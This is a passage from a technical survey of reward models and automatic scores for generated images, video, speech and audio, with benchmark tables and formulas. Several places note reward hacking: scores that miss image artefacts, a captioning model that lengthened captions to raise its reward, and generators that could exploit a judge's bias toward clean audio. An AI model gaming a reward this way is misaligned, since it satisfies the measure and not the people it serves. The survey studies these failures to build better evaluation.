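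Detection also fails when a prompt is not literal. If someone asks for "a lawyer who is a shark in the courtroom", a detector would reward a picture that includes an actual shark. For such prompts, *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses four multiple-choice questions, answered by a multimodal model, to check whether the intended subject is visible, the figurative object is absent, the scene is plausible, and the meaning comes across.

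Newer tests rely less on detectors and more on asking models questions. GenEval, which Su and colleagues used, relies on the detector Mask2Former, while GenEval2 asks a vision-language model a simple question about each detail. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports GenEval2 results from two vision-language models answering the same questions, which makes it easier to notice when a gain depends on one model's mistakes.

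### Asking whether the image shows the prompt

VQAScore uses one question for the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues insert the prompt into the template "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no" and give the resulting question and the image to a vision-language model. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes".

Using the probability of "Yes" matters because models can be strongly biased toward that answer. On Winoground, LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No". If a model answers "Yes" for two images, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, the probabilities still rank the images even though the answers are the same.

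With a model that Lin and colleagues trained for the purpose, VQAScore passed 46.0% of Winoground items, compared with 7.8% for CLIPScore. The method also improves whenever a better vision-language model becomes available. Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, ran the same procedure with Qwen3.5-27B and it passed 75.5%, not far below people. They also compared scores with human ratings of how well images fit their prompts, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order. CLIPScore reached 0.17, ImageReward 0.34, PickScore 0.35, the original VQAScore 0.55 and VQAScore with Qwen3.5-27B 0.70. (These ratings come from the GenAI-Bench that Lin and colleagues built. An unrelated preference test has the same name, and the other GenAI-Bench results in this section come from that one.)

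ImageReward and PickScore did much worse here than VQAScore, but they were built to predict broader preferences. VQAScore is narrower, and Lin and colleagues state that it does not measure aesthetics or motion. For video, they average the score over sampled frames, and four frames work nearly as well as 36. Shuffling the frames would not change the average, so this version cannot distinguish a door opening from the same door closing.

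### Artefacts that most scores miss

An image can contain everything in the prompt and still show a tennis racket that bends the wrong way or a person with three arms. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether common scores penalise such artefacts. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with two images for the same prompt, only one of which has artefacts. For accuracy, a tie between the two images counts as half right.

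| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| Yes/no prompt match (ORM) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPSv2 performs close to chance. MANIQA, a learned predictor of image quality, preferred the flawed image more often than chance would explain, perhaps because it measures sharpness and noise, and a third arm can be sharp and well lit. When Grounding DINO or the yes/no model scores the two images differently, it usually favours the clean one. But both models give the two images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, in the detector's case because it still recognises a distorted racket as a racket.

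The best result came from ArtifactReward, which Hong and colleagues made by asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They refined the wording of the question automatically, using about 200 images labelled for artefacts, so it had an advantage over scores not tuned for this task. Still, the result suggests that a general vision-language model can detect many of these faults if asked about them.

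### VisionReward: a checklist with weights

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to a long list of yes/no questions about an image or video. The image list has 61 questions, grouped into 18 narrow dimensions and five broad ones. The video list has 64 questions, grouped into 20 narrow dimensions and nine broad ones: composition, quality, fidelity, safety, match to the text, stability, amount of movement, physical plausibility and whether objects keep their shape. Each narrow dimension has a scale of grades, which the researchers split into questions such as "Are the details relatively refined?"

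Annotators gave about 5 million answers to these questions, covering 48,000 images and 33,000 videos, and agreed with each other about 89% of the time. Xu and colleagues then trained the vision-language model CogVLM2 and its video version to give the same answers. They balanced the examples so that each question had about as many "yes" as "no" answers, because otherwise a model could score well on questions about rare faults by always giving the common answer.

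The reward is a weighted sum of the answers:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if the answer to question i is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues found the weights by logistic regression on human preferences, with the difference between two outputs' answers as the input. This is the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, with the checklist total as the score. Suppose two videos differ on three answers. Video A has smooth movement, with a weight of 0.6, and a stable camera, with a weight of 0.3. Video B has finer detail, with a weight of 0.4. A's total is 0.5 higher, which gives it a 62% chance of being preferred, and anyone can see which answers produced that result. The weights are also cheap to learn, because the video version has only 64 of them, and 1,795 preference pairs were enough to fit them.

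When a reward is a sum of yes-or-no answers, any fault that no question covers has no effect on it. Strong answers on lighting and composition can outweigh a serious failure elsewhere, because each answer adds the same amount whatever the others are. Using only "yes" or "no" also discards the model's confidence, which VQAScore keeps.

### Choosing training pairs across dimensions

Xu and colleagues used VisionReward to choose preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator directly on such pairs. If the output with the higher total score always wins, a video can win because it is sharper even though it follows the prompt less well. They therefore added up the weighted answers within each dimension and kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on every dimension.

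In a test with the video generator CogVideoX-5B, selection by total score produced 5,270 pairs. In 1,456 of them (28%), the winner was worse on at least one dimension. The score for matching the text was 1.733 before training, 1.697 after training on all 5,270 pairs, and 1.766 after training on 5,028 pairs that met the stricter rule. The total score rose from 4.303 to 4.515 with the first set and to 4.573 with the second.

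The rule did not prevent every loss. The score for movement fell from 0.053 to 0.034 without the rule and to 0.042 with it, so the videos became more static either way. VisionReward also supplied all of these scores, so they measure changes in the reward rather than whether people would prefer the videos.

### How VisionReward compares with earlier models

VisionReward's clearest advantage is on six-second videos. On MonetBench, a test that Xu and colleagues built, it matched people's choices between videos 72.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for HPSv2 applied to video and 54.9% for VideoScore, an earlier video model. The test videos came from the same three generators as its training videos, which probably helped.

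The other results are closer. On GenAI-Bench, which has two-second videos, VisionReward reached 74.4% and PickScore, an image scorer, reached 75.4%. Single frames seem to contain most of the relevant information in such short clips. For images, VisionReward reached 81.7% on HPDv2, below HPSv2's 83.3%. On MonetBench's images, VisionReward reached 59.5% and PickScore 57.6%, but with 500 pairs that difference is within the margin of error. The checklist makes an image score easier to explain but does not clearly make it more accurate.

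### Separate scores for video

VideoReward, the model from Liu and colleagues' VideoAlign project, takes a simpler approach. It gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text, each learned from annotators' separate judgments. The model samples two frames a second, at about 448 by 448 pixels, and passes them to Qwen2-VL-2B with the prompt.

The usual design computes all the scores from the model's final vector, which combines the video with the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that the same video could receive different visual quality scores when paired with different prompts. To prevent this, they put the video first, then a special marker for visual quality and one for motion quality, then the prompt, and finally a marker for text match. The model computes each score from the vector at its own marker. Since each position in this kind of language model can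 use information only from earlier positions, the prompt cannot affect the visual and motion quality scores.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent, without ties, on VideoGen-RewardBench, which the same team built from videos by newer generators.

| Model | Overall | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 50.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 |
| VisionReward | 67.6 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
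| VideoReward | 73.6 | 75.7 | 74.7 | 72.2 |

On the older GenAI-Bench videos, the three models score almost the same, at 71.7%, 72.4% and 72.9%. VideoScore therefore stopped being useful when the generators changed. Its training videos were short and full of flaws that newer generators largely avoid, so it had learned to detect problems that no longer separated good videos from bad ones. VideoReward's training data came mostly from newer generators, which gives it an advantage that will probably fade in the same way.

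The sampling rate also limits which defects a reward model can detect. VideoReward processes one frame in 12 of a video with 24 frames a second, so it has a one-in-12 chance of sampling a glitch that lasts a single frame. Liu and colleagues found that more frames and higher resolution generally improved accuracy, but both increase the computation needed for each score.

### Scoring the image before it becomes pixels

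Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Many of them work on a latent, a compressed representation of the image, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. HPSv3 and similar scorers need those pixels. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiNa-LRM, a reward model that scores the latent directly. It reuses the main network of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which already processes latents, and adds a small network that turns the main network's internal features into a score.

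Because the generator's network learned from noisy latents, DiNa-LRM adds noise before scoring:

noisy latent = (1 − t) × latent + t × noise

At the default setting of t = 0.4, the input is 60% latent and 40% noise. Noise hides detail, so a comparison between two noisy latents should be less certain. The training formula includes this:

P(A preferred) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(2s²)), where s² = 2t² + 0.01

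As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a score difference of 0.2, the formula gives a 92% chance that people prefer A when there is no noise, 60% at t = 0.4 and 55% at t = 0.8. A version trained only on clean latents averaged 64.9% accuracy over four preference test sets. Training on all noise levels raised this to 70.7% without the noise-dependent uncertainty, and the full method reached 71.5%.

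Scoring each image at three noise levels and combining the features raised DiNa-LRM's average to 72.5%, compared with 74.8% for HPSv3 and 65.3% to 70.5% for the CLIP-based scores. The gap with HPSv3 was smallest on HPDv3, the source of DiNa-LRM's training data, where DiNa-LRM scored 75.0% and HPSv3 76.0%. On ImageRewardDB, the scores were 60.3% and 67.0%. DiNa-LRM's HPDv3 result is surprisingly good for a network of 2 billion parameters, since Ma and colleagues got 66.3% from a vision-language model of that size. Learning to generate images may teach a network more about how they look than learning to describe them.

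DiNa-LRM's main benefit is that it needs less memory and computation. Liu, Yang and colleagues measured one training update with ReFL, a method that adjusts the generator by following the reward's gradient. For a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image, DiNa-LRM reduced peak memory by 51.4% and the computation for the reward by 71.1% compared with HPSv3. Some of this reduction comes from skipping the decoder, and some presumably from using a network less than a third the size of HPSv3's.

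A score computed from latents may miss faults that appear only in the pixels, and the researchers report that training against it for a long time can add unwanted objects to images or change their style. It also works only with generators that use the same kind of latent, whereas a scorer that takes pixels can judge an image from any source, including a photograph.

### Checking a text against an image

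For understanding tasks, the corresponding indicator is whether the image supports each claim in the text. A typical method splits the text into claims, turns each into a yes/no question, has a vision-language model answer the questions from the image, and averages the probabilities of "yes".

This goes wrong when the correct answer is "no". Suppose a caption describes "a street with no cars", and the generated question is "Are there cars in the street?" For an accurate caption, the model should answer "no", which lowers the score. DEPICT, the method that Ramos and colleagues developed, solves this by having the model answer each question twice, once from the image and once from the text alone. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

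agreement = P(yes from image) × P(yes from text) + P(no from image) × P(no from text)

If the probability of "no" is 0.90 from the image and 0.95 from the caption, and "yes" has the remaining probability in each case, the agreement is 0.86. The older method would have given this accurate caption 0.10. DEPICT then averages over the questions, weighting each by the absolute difference between P(yes from text) and P(no from text), so a question that the text does not settle counts for little. The final score is the average of this result and a VQAScore for the whole text.

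On a multiple-choice test of captions with negations, the older method was right 19.1% of the time with Qwen3.5-27B, which is below chance. Scoring by agreement raised this to 88.3%, but plain VQAScore with the same model reached 84.7%, so most of the improvement only corrects errors caused by splitting the text up. On Winoground, where the relations between the parts matter most, agreement scoring passed 65.8% of items and VQAScore passed 75.5%. Combining the two gave 86.9% on negation and 74.5% on Winoground. The combination also correlated slightly better with human ratings than VQAScore did on all three collections that Ramos and colleagues tried.

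Separate questions show which claim failed, which a single probability cannot do. They take more computation in understanding tasks than in generation, because each answer a model writes about an image needs its own questions. In generation, the questions and the text-only answers are computed once per prompt and reused for every image.

Ramos and colleagues tested captions and image prompts, so the results may not apply to long answers, where claims depend on each other and some concern facts outside the picture. A fully supported answer can also be unhelpful. Hessel and colleagues found a similar limit with CLIPScore, which matched people's preference between two human-written captions 99.3% of the time when one was wrong for the image, but only 56.5% of the time when both were correct.

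## Measuring the quality of speech and other sound

DEPICT uses questions to check whether an image supports a text's claims. The nearest equivalent for synthetic speech is to transcribe it and compare the transcript with the script. A transcript covers only the words, so developers use other indicators for the voice, its pitch and how clean the recording is.

### Word errors and the recogniser's confidence

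The word error rate compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the intended text:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the intended text

If a voice misreads one word and skips another in a 20-word sentence, its word error rate is 10%. The character error rate counts characters instead, which suits languages such as Chinese that do not put spaces between words. Both rates catch skipped, repeated and misread words, but not flat delivery. They also depend on the speech recogniser, which may misspell a rare name that the voice pronounced correctly or guess a slurred word from its context.

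The recogniser's likelihood for the intended text is a finer measure. A recogniser gives each token a probability based on the audio and the earlier tokens, and the logarithms add up:

log P(text | audio) = sum of log P(token | audio, earlier tokens)

A speech recogniser may transcribe "Canberra" correctly in two recordings, for a word error rate of zero in both, but give the word a probability of 0.98 in one and 0.60 in the other. The log-likelihoods, −0.02 and −0.51, still separate the clear recording from the unclear one. An unusual name lowers the likelihood even when the voice pronounces it well, but this matters little in GRPO, which compares recordings of the same sentence. A more serious problem is that the likelihood has no term for intonation. An even, careful reading may be the easiest to recognise, which could be one reason Shin and colleagues' Korean voice became monotonous.

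### Voice and pitch

Speaker similarity matters when a generator has to copy a voice from a short sample. The network that computes it has to recognise the same person in different moods, so it learns to ignore much of what makes a delivery lively or dull. The output is also compared against the sample as the target, including any whispering or background noise.

Pitch variation is usually the standard deviation of the fundamental frequency, the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Semitones are a better unit than hertz because they match how people hear intervals:

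semitones = 12 × log₂(frequency / reference frequency)

A rise from 100 to 120 hertz and a rise from 200 to 240 hertz are both 3.2 semitones, although the second is twice as large in hertz. This indicator would have detected the flattening of the Korean voice. But it cannot distinguish lively speech from erratic speech, because stressing the wrong words produces as much variation as stressing the right ones. More variation is also not always better, since a news bulletin needs less than a bedtime story.

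### Predicted listener ratings

Among MOS predictors, DNSMOS is for evaluating noise suppressors, UTMOS is for synthetic and converted voices, and NISQA also predicts separate attributes such as noisiness and loudness. These predictors can fail on speech unlike their training data. *AudioJudge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested UTMOS on choosing the better of two clips. UTMOS was right on 77.5% of English pairs and 71.5% of Mandarin pairs, but only 53.5% of Thai pairs.

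*Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025), by Tjandra and colleagues, rates speech, music and other sound on four scales instead of one. Production quality covers technical matters such as clarity. Production complexity is how much is going on in the recording. Content enjoyment is how much people like listening to it, and content usefulness is how suitable it is as material for making something else. A higher complexity score doesn't mean a better recording, so a reward that included complexity could favour a voice with music behind it over the same voice alone.

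### How well the indicators match listeners

*SpeechJudge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared most of these indicators on the same recordings. The dataset has 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips in Chinese, English and a mixture of the two, and 69 annotators chose the more natural clip in each pair. The test set has 1,000 pairs on which every annotator chose the same winner, so label noise is a smaller problem than it was for close MOS pairs. The generators copied ordinary voices in 400 "regular" pairs, and emotional, accented or whispering voices and video game characters in 600 "expressive" pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

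| Indicator | Regular | Expressive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 59.3 | 57.0 | 57.9 |
| Speaker similarity | 47.5 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| DNSMOS | 61.0 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
| UTMOS | 54.0 | 53.5 | 53.7 |
| Audiobox content enjoyment | 69.3 | 55.2 | 60.8 |
| Audiobox content usefulness | 61.3 | 54.7 | 57.3 |
| Audiobox production quality | 61.3 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Audiobox production complexity | 39.3 | 48.7 | 44.9 |

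Guessing on 1,000 pairs would usually give between 47% and 53%, so UTMOS is barely better than chance. Content enjoyment does fairly well on ordinary voices but loses most of its advantage on expressive ones. Speaker similarity is below chance, perhaps because a faithful copy of a whisper or a strong accent sounds less natural than a poor copy. Zhang and colleagues also tried two deepfake detectors, assuming that speech that seems less fake is more natural. One was right only 38.3% of the time, so the traces that reveal synthetic speech are evidently not the ones that make it sound unnatural to listeners.

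The result for word errors understates their importance. Zhang and colleagues noticed that people tend to choose the more intelligible clip whatever its delivery, so they removed every pair whose word error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more. This cut the number of pairs with a clear winner from 79,000 to 44,000. Word errors presumably predict people's choices much better in the 35,000 removed pairs.

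### Asking an audio model to judge

General audio models, which accept sound and answer in text, can judge speech without special training. On the same 1,000 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 69.1%, higher than any of the indicators, and the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 60.6%.

Manakul and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o-Audio perceives speech by asking it simple questions about two clips. When the clips were separate files, it did no better than guessing on whether two pronunciations of a word matched (46.0%) and on which speaker was faster (46.9%). Joining the clips into one recording raised accuracy on pronunciation to 66.0%, close to the 69.5% that people achieved. Joining the clips and adding four solved examples raised accuracy on speed to only 55.3%, compared with 77.8% for people.

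The order of the clips also affected the answers. When judging speaking rate, GPT-4o-Audio chose whichever clip came second in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. A developer can run each pair both ways and discard inconsistent verdicts, but that doubles the number of comparisons and would leave no usable verdict on about half of these pairs. When people had rated two spoken answers as equal, the model chose the longer one more often (49.3% of the time) than the shorter one (37.9%).

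These errors partly average out over many outputs. Manakul and colleagues used three separate prompts to have Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the words, the sound quality and the expression, then took a majority vote. The resulting ranking of 13 voice systems correlated with people's ranking at 0.91. As with HPSv2's ranking of image generators, this correlation is weak evidence of accuracy on single outputs.

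*Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, by Chiang, Wang and colleagues, reports a better result on emotion, volume, pace, emphasis and pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. The task was to judge whether voices followed style instructions or played a role, and a failure to sound angry on request is probably easier to hear than a small difference between two competent readings. All of these audio models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may detect more.

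### Training a judge of naturalness

Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models, one scalar and one generative, on 42,000 of their pairs, starting both from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They trained the scalar model with the Bradley-Terry loss. The generative model writes about prosody, pacing, articulation and overall naturalness before scoring both clips. They first trained it to imitate comparisons written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, using only those in which Gemini chose the same clip as people did. They then trained it with GRPO on the pairs that Gemini got wrong, with a reward of 1 for matching people's choice and −1 otherwise.

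The scalar model reached 72.7% on the test set. The generative model reached 75.3% after imitation, 77.2% after GRPO, and 79.4% when it judged each pair ten times and took the majority verdict. Most of the generative model's advantage comes from expressive voices, where it leads by 76.0% to 69.5%, compared with 79.0% to 77.5% on regular voices. On MOS-RMBench, scalar models did better than generative ones, which may be partly because that benchmark probably contains less expressive speech.

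Some of the generative model's remaining errors occur on pairs where one clip is clean but robotic and the other is slightly noisy but lively. The model can give too much weight to cleanness, which is worrying in a reward because a generator could learn to exploit it.

### GSRM: reasoning from measured pitch and timing

*GSRM* (Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2026) bases its model's reasoning on acoustic measurements. The training and test data come from 6,579 synthetic conversations, which average 49 seconds and have about seven raters each. The raters scored overall human-likeness and six narrower qualities: strength of expression, whether the expression suits the context, intonation, pacing, the naturalness of breaths and fillers, and mispronunciation. The paper uses another 490 conversations from a different speech model to test whether the results carry over.

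Shen and colleagues produced the reasoning examples as follows. Software aligned each transcript with the sound and kept only the vowels, which carry most of the information about intonation and pacing. For each vowel, it measured the average, variation and slope of the pitch, the average and variation of the loudness, and the duration. It then converted the numbers into labels such as "low" or "very high". GPT-4o received the labels and the transcript, but not the audio, and wrote notes on each utterance's purpose, fillers, strengths and possible problems. Finally, GPT-4o received the notes and the listeners' ratings and wrote an explanation connecting them.

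Qwen2.5-Omni-7B then learned from 4,579 examples to write the notes, the explanation and the ratings from the audio alone. The finished model does not measure pitch, so a remark in its notes about a rising vowel is a prediction and may be wrong even if the rating is right. The explanations may also be rationalisations, since GPT-4o knew the ratings when it wrote the examples. The notes still improve the ratings, as training without them lowered the correlation with listeners by about 0.08. Leaving the pitch features out of the examples lowered it by more than 0.12, while loudness mattered least of the features.

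The table gives each predictor's correlation with listeners' average ratings of human-likeness. GSRM's scores are averages over 16 runs.

| Predictor | Same generator as training | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| NISQA | −0.174 | 0.164 |
| UTMOSv2 | −0.191 | 0.196 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the audio | −0.050 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the acoustic labels as text | 0.133 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, trained to give ratings only | 0.215 | 0.252 |
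| Audiobox Aesthetics, retrained on the same data | 0.384 | 0.236 |
| GSRM | 0.401 | 0.465 |

Gemini did better when given the acoustic labels than when given the recording, so its weakness seems to be in processing audio rather than in reasoning. On the familiar generator, the retrained Audiobox model nearly matches GSRM on correlation and has a lower mean squared error (0.228 against 0.332). GSRM's main advantage is on the new generator, which is valuable in a reward model because training keeps changing the generator it has to score.

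Shen and colleagues describe GSRM as approaching human consistency because two random halves of the rating panel correlate at only 0.532 on the new generator. They treat this figure as an upper limit, but it isn't one. Each half-panel average contains noise, while GSRM's comparison is with the average of the whole panel, which contains less. If the halves are of equal size, the standard correction gives

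reliability of the full average = 2 × 0.532 / (1 + 0.532) = 0.69

highest possible correlation = √0.69 = 0.83

GSRM's 0.465 is therefore a large improvement over older predictors but still far from the limit.

GSRM also worked as a training signal. Shen and colleagues used it, with added ratings for the content of the replies, to train an internal speech model on 9,200 spoken prompts. Raters found the trained model more natural than the original in 82% of comparisons and less natural in 12%. They also preferred its intonation, by 66% to 16%. In the Korean experiment, by contrast, training on a transcript-based reward had made intonation worse.

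### UniSRM: one judge for four speech tasks

A reading can sound natural and still be wrong for the scene or the conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSRM*, trained one model on four tasks, with different dimensions for each:

- choosing between two clips of the same sentence, based on fidelity to the text, speaker similarity, prosody, and naturalness with audio quality
- rating a single clip on seven aspects, using listeners' ratings from QualiSpeech
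- choosing the clip that better fits a written scene, based on the text, the style and naturalness
- choosing the better next turn in a spoken dialogue, based on intent, speaker consistency, context, emotion and naturalness

Only the QualiSpeech ratings came directly from listeners. For the other tasks, versions of Gemini scored each clip on every dimension. People then checked the reinforcement learning and test data, and the researchers kept only examples on which the majority agreed with the label. This removes wrong labels but also every pair on which the majority didn't agree with Gemini, so accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates agreement with listeners in general.

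The model, again based on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, first learned to write a short explanation and a score for each dimension, followed by a verdict. In the GRPO stage, the reward combined three parts, which were correct format, correct verdict, and the share of dimensions on which the model ranked the two clips the same way as the label. For example, if the label rates clip A higher on text, prosody and naturalness and equal to clip B on speaker similarity, a model that gets all but naturalness right earns 0.75 for the third part. This part is meant to stop the model from reaching the right verdict with scores that don't support it.

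The next table gives accuracy in per cent on the three tasks with pairs. The scene task has separate English and Chinese tests.

| Judge | Same sentence | Scene, English | Scene, Chinese | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 59.2 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 84.1 |
| UTMOS | 50.2 | 33.2 | 48.2 | 40.5 |
| DNSMOS | 49.8 | 53.5 | 63.0 | 50.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.7 | 67.3 | 63.5 | 82.4 |
| UniSRM, imitation only | 60.2 | 67.2 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
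| UniSRM, GRPO without the dimension reward | 60.4 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.5 |
| UniSRM, full training | 65.1 | 85.6 | 91.3 | 88.9 |

UTMOS chose the wrong clip in two-thirds of the English scene pairs. The right clips are human recordings and many of the wrong ones are synthetic, so UTMOS probably rates clean synthetic speech above real speech. Word error rate does surprisingly well on dialogue because many of the wrong replies contain the wrong words. UniSRM's 4.8-point lead over word error rate is therefore a better measure of what it adds on dialogue than its 88.9% accuracy.

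UniSRM's large gains on its own test carry over only partly to the harder test of matching listeners' ratings from other collections. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.50 on BVCC, compared with 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On SOMOS, which was not in its training data, its correlation was 0.26 on the cleaned version and 0.23 on the full one, about the same as Gemini's.

SpeechJudge's generative model also fell from 77.2% on its own test to 57.2% on UniSRM's same-sentence pairs. The two tests measure different things, since UniSRM's labels include speaker similarity and SpeechJudge's cover only naturalness. Developers should check what a speech reward's labels mean before choosing it by its published accuracy.

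### Scoring a turn in a conversation

*SDiaReward* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a scalar reward model for spoken dialogue. The model receives the audio and transcripts of the earlier turns, followed by a candidate final turn. An instruction tells it to score either how natural and coherent the speech sounds or how much the wording resembles spontaneous talk. The model, based on Qwen2.5-Omni, averages its internal vectors over the whole sequence to produce the score. In the 7-billion-parameter version, averaging gave 96.7% accuracy, compared with 50.1% when the score came from the last vector alone.

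Lu and colleagues built training pairs for each of the two criteria, sound and wording. For sound, they paired human speech (YouTube conversations, acted dialogues and studio recordings) with synthetic versions of the same words, and labelled the human version as preferred. For wording, they used a language model to write formal dialogues and rewrite them with fillers and fragments. They converted both versions to audio with the same speech generator, so audio quality could not determine the result.

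Lu and colleagues were concerned that the model would learn to give high scores to clean studio sound even when the dialogue was worse. The Bradley-Terry loss does not prevent this, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. They therefore added a centring term:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) + λ × (r(preferred) + r(rejected))²

Scores of 5.4 and 4.6 for a studio pair differ by the same amount as 0.4 and −0.4, but the added term is 100λ for the first pair and zero for the second. This discourages the model from giving every studio recording a high score. The average score of preferred dialogues fell from about 5.03 to 0.32, and accuracy rose from 95.4% to 96.7%. But the median preferred studio dialogue scored −0.24, while preferred YouTube dialogues clustered around 0.8, so scores from different kinds of recording are still not comparable.

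The term also does not correct a preference for clean or noisy sound within a pair. In the YouTube pairs, the preferred version is a real recording, often with background noise, and the rejected one is synthetic, so a model could learn to prefer the noise. SDiaReward's accuracy on these pairs was 100%, which is what such a shortcut would produce. It also recognised the human version in 91% to 98% of pairs made with three speech generators that were not in its training data. The model is therefore unlikely to rely on one generator's artefacts, but it could still rely on the background of the human recordings.

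In judging sound, SDiaReward agreed with the labels 96.6% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.4% for SpeechJudge's model. In judging wording, Gemini did slightly better than SDiaReward (98.8% against 97.2%), presumably because the transcript contains most of the evidence. However, listeners agreed with the labels only 76.7% of the time on 20 randomly chosen pairs, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so the labels are less certain than the models' scores suggest. A model that agrees with the labels much more often than people do may be using differences that people do not notice or mind.

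Ji, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *WavReward*, took a different approach, with single exchanges instead of long conversations and scores from 1 to 5 instead of pairs. Their 30,000 examples include several replies to the same spoken request. A reply with unreasonable content gets the lowest score, one with suitable content in the wrong tone gets a middle score, and one that is right in both gets the highest. A pleasant voice therefore cannot make up for a wrong answer. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its reasoning and a score p, and its reward falls as p moves away from the human score g:

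reward = 10 × exp(−(p − g)² / (2σ²))

With σ = 1, an exact score earns 10, an error of one point 6.1 and an error of two points 1.4. Accuracy rose from 55.1% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni to 91.5%. Many of the wrong replies have deliberate and obvious faults, such as an angry voice where the user asked for a happy one, so the result is weak evidence about subtler differences.

Automated judges match human preferences less well when comparing generated conversations with real ones. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for dialogues with several speakers, reports agreement of 65% to 73% between its judge and individual annotators, and 66% to 82% between its judge and the majority, depending on the dimension. The scoring gives half a point when only the judge or only the human reference calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would score at least 50%.

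### Matching text and sound

CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP, and its similarity score measures how well a recording fits a description. Developers can use this score to evaluate sound generated from text, or to evaluate a caption for an existing recording. The score can indicate whether a description mentions roughly the right sounds, but earlier studies found that it agrees only weakly with people's judgments.

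In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences*, Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues (2025) kept CLAP's encoders but replaced cosine similarity with a small trained network. The network joins the audio and caption vectors, each with 512 numbers, and outputs a score from 0 to 1. It can learn, for example, that people dislike an awkward caption even when it names the right sounds. They trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss on about 2,400 caption pairs on which all four annotators agreed, plus examples that paired a recording with an unrelated caption.

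Hegde and colleagues used this reward to train a captioning model. They added a length penalty because early versions earned higher rewards by writing longer captions. They then compared the new captions with the old ones. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measure favoured the new caption, and the average difference between that measure and listeners' judgments.

| Measure | Ordinary clips | Difficult clips | Average distance from listeners |
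|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners | 48.0 | 53.9 | – |
| Sentence-BERT | 50.0 | 64.9 | 4.35 |
| FENSE | 43.2 | 85.6 | 11.78 |
| CLAP similarity | 42.7 | 47.6 | 5.55 |
| Trained reward | 51.8 | 59.1 | 4.19 |

Sentence-BERT compares the meaning of a caption with that of human-written captions, and FENSE adds a check for errors in the wording. The trained reward's overall percentage is closest to the listeners', but its lead over Sentence-BERT is too small to matter. FENSE did poorly partly because Hegde and colleagues chose the difficult clips by their low FENSE scores, so almost any new caption would probably score higher. Matching the overall percentage is also a lenient standard, since a measure could match it and still disagree with listeners on many individual pairs.

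The older metrics BLEU and CIDEr, which count word sequences shared with human-written captions, did worse on the researchers' own recordings. Listeners preferred the new captions for 53.4% of ordinary clips and 59.1% of difficult ones, but both metrics scored the old captions higher on both sets. Like the listeners, the trained reward ranked the new captions higher, but it did so more often, in 64.5% and 69.9% of pairs, perhaps because training had aimed to raise that score.

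## Measuring whether sound and picture match

CLAP compares sound with text, but when a generator produces a video with a soundtrack, the sound also has to fit the picture. *Diverse and Aligned Audio-to-Video Generation via Text-to-Video Model Adaptation* (Yariv, Gat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes semantic alignment, where the sound matches what is on screen, from temporal alignment, where the sound occurs at the right moment. A miaow when a dog barks on screen is a semantic mismatch, and a bark half a second after the dog's mouth opens is a temporal one.

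### Onsets, offsets and similarity

Yariv and colleagues also introduced AV-Align, which tests timing by comparing sudden changes. An onset detector finds the moments at which sounds start. Optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the picture moves between frames, shows when movement peaks. An onset or a peak counts as matched if the other modality has one within a window of three frames. If A is the set of sound onsets and V is the set of motion peaks, then

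AV-Align = (matched onsets + matched peaks) / (2 × |A ∪ V|)

where |A ∪ V| is the number of separate events, with each matched pair counted once. Four onsets and five peaks that form three matched pairs make six events, so the score is (3 + 3) / 12 = 0.5.

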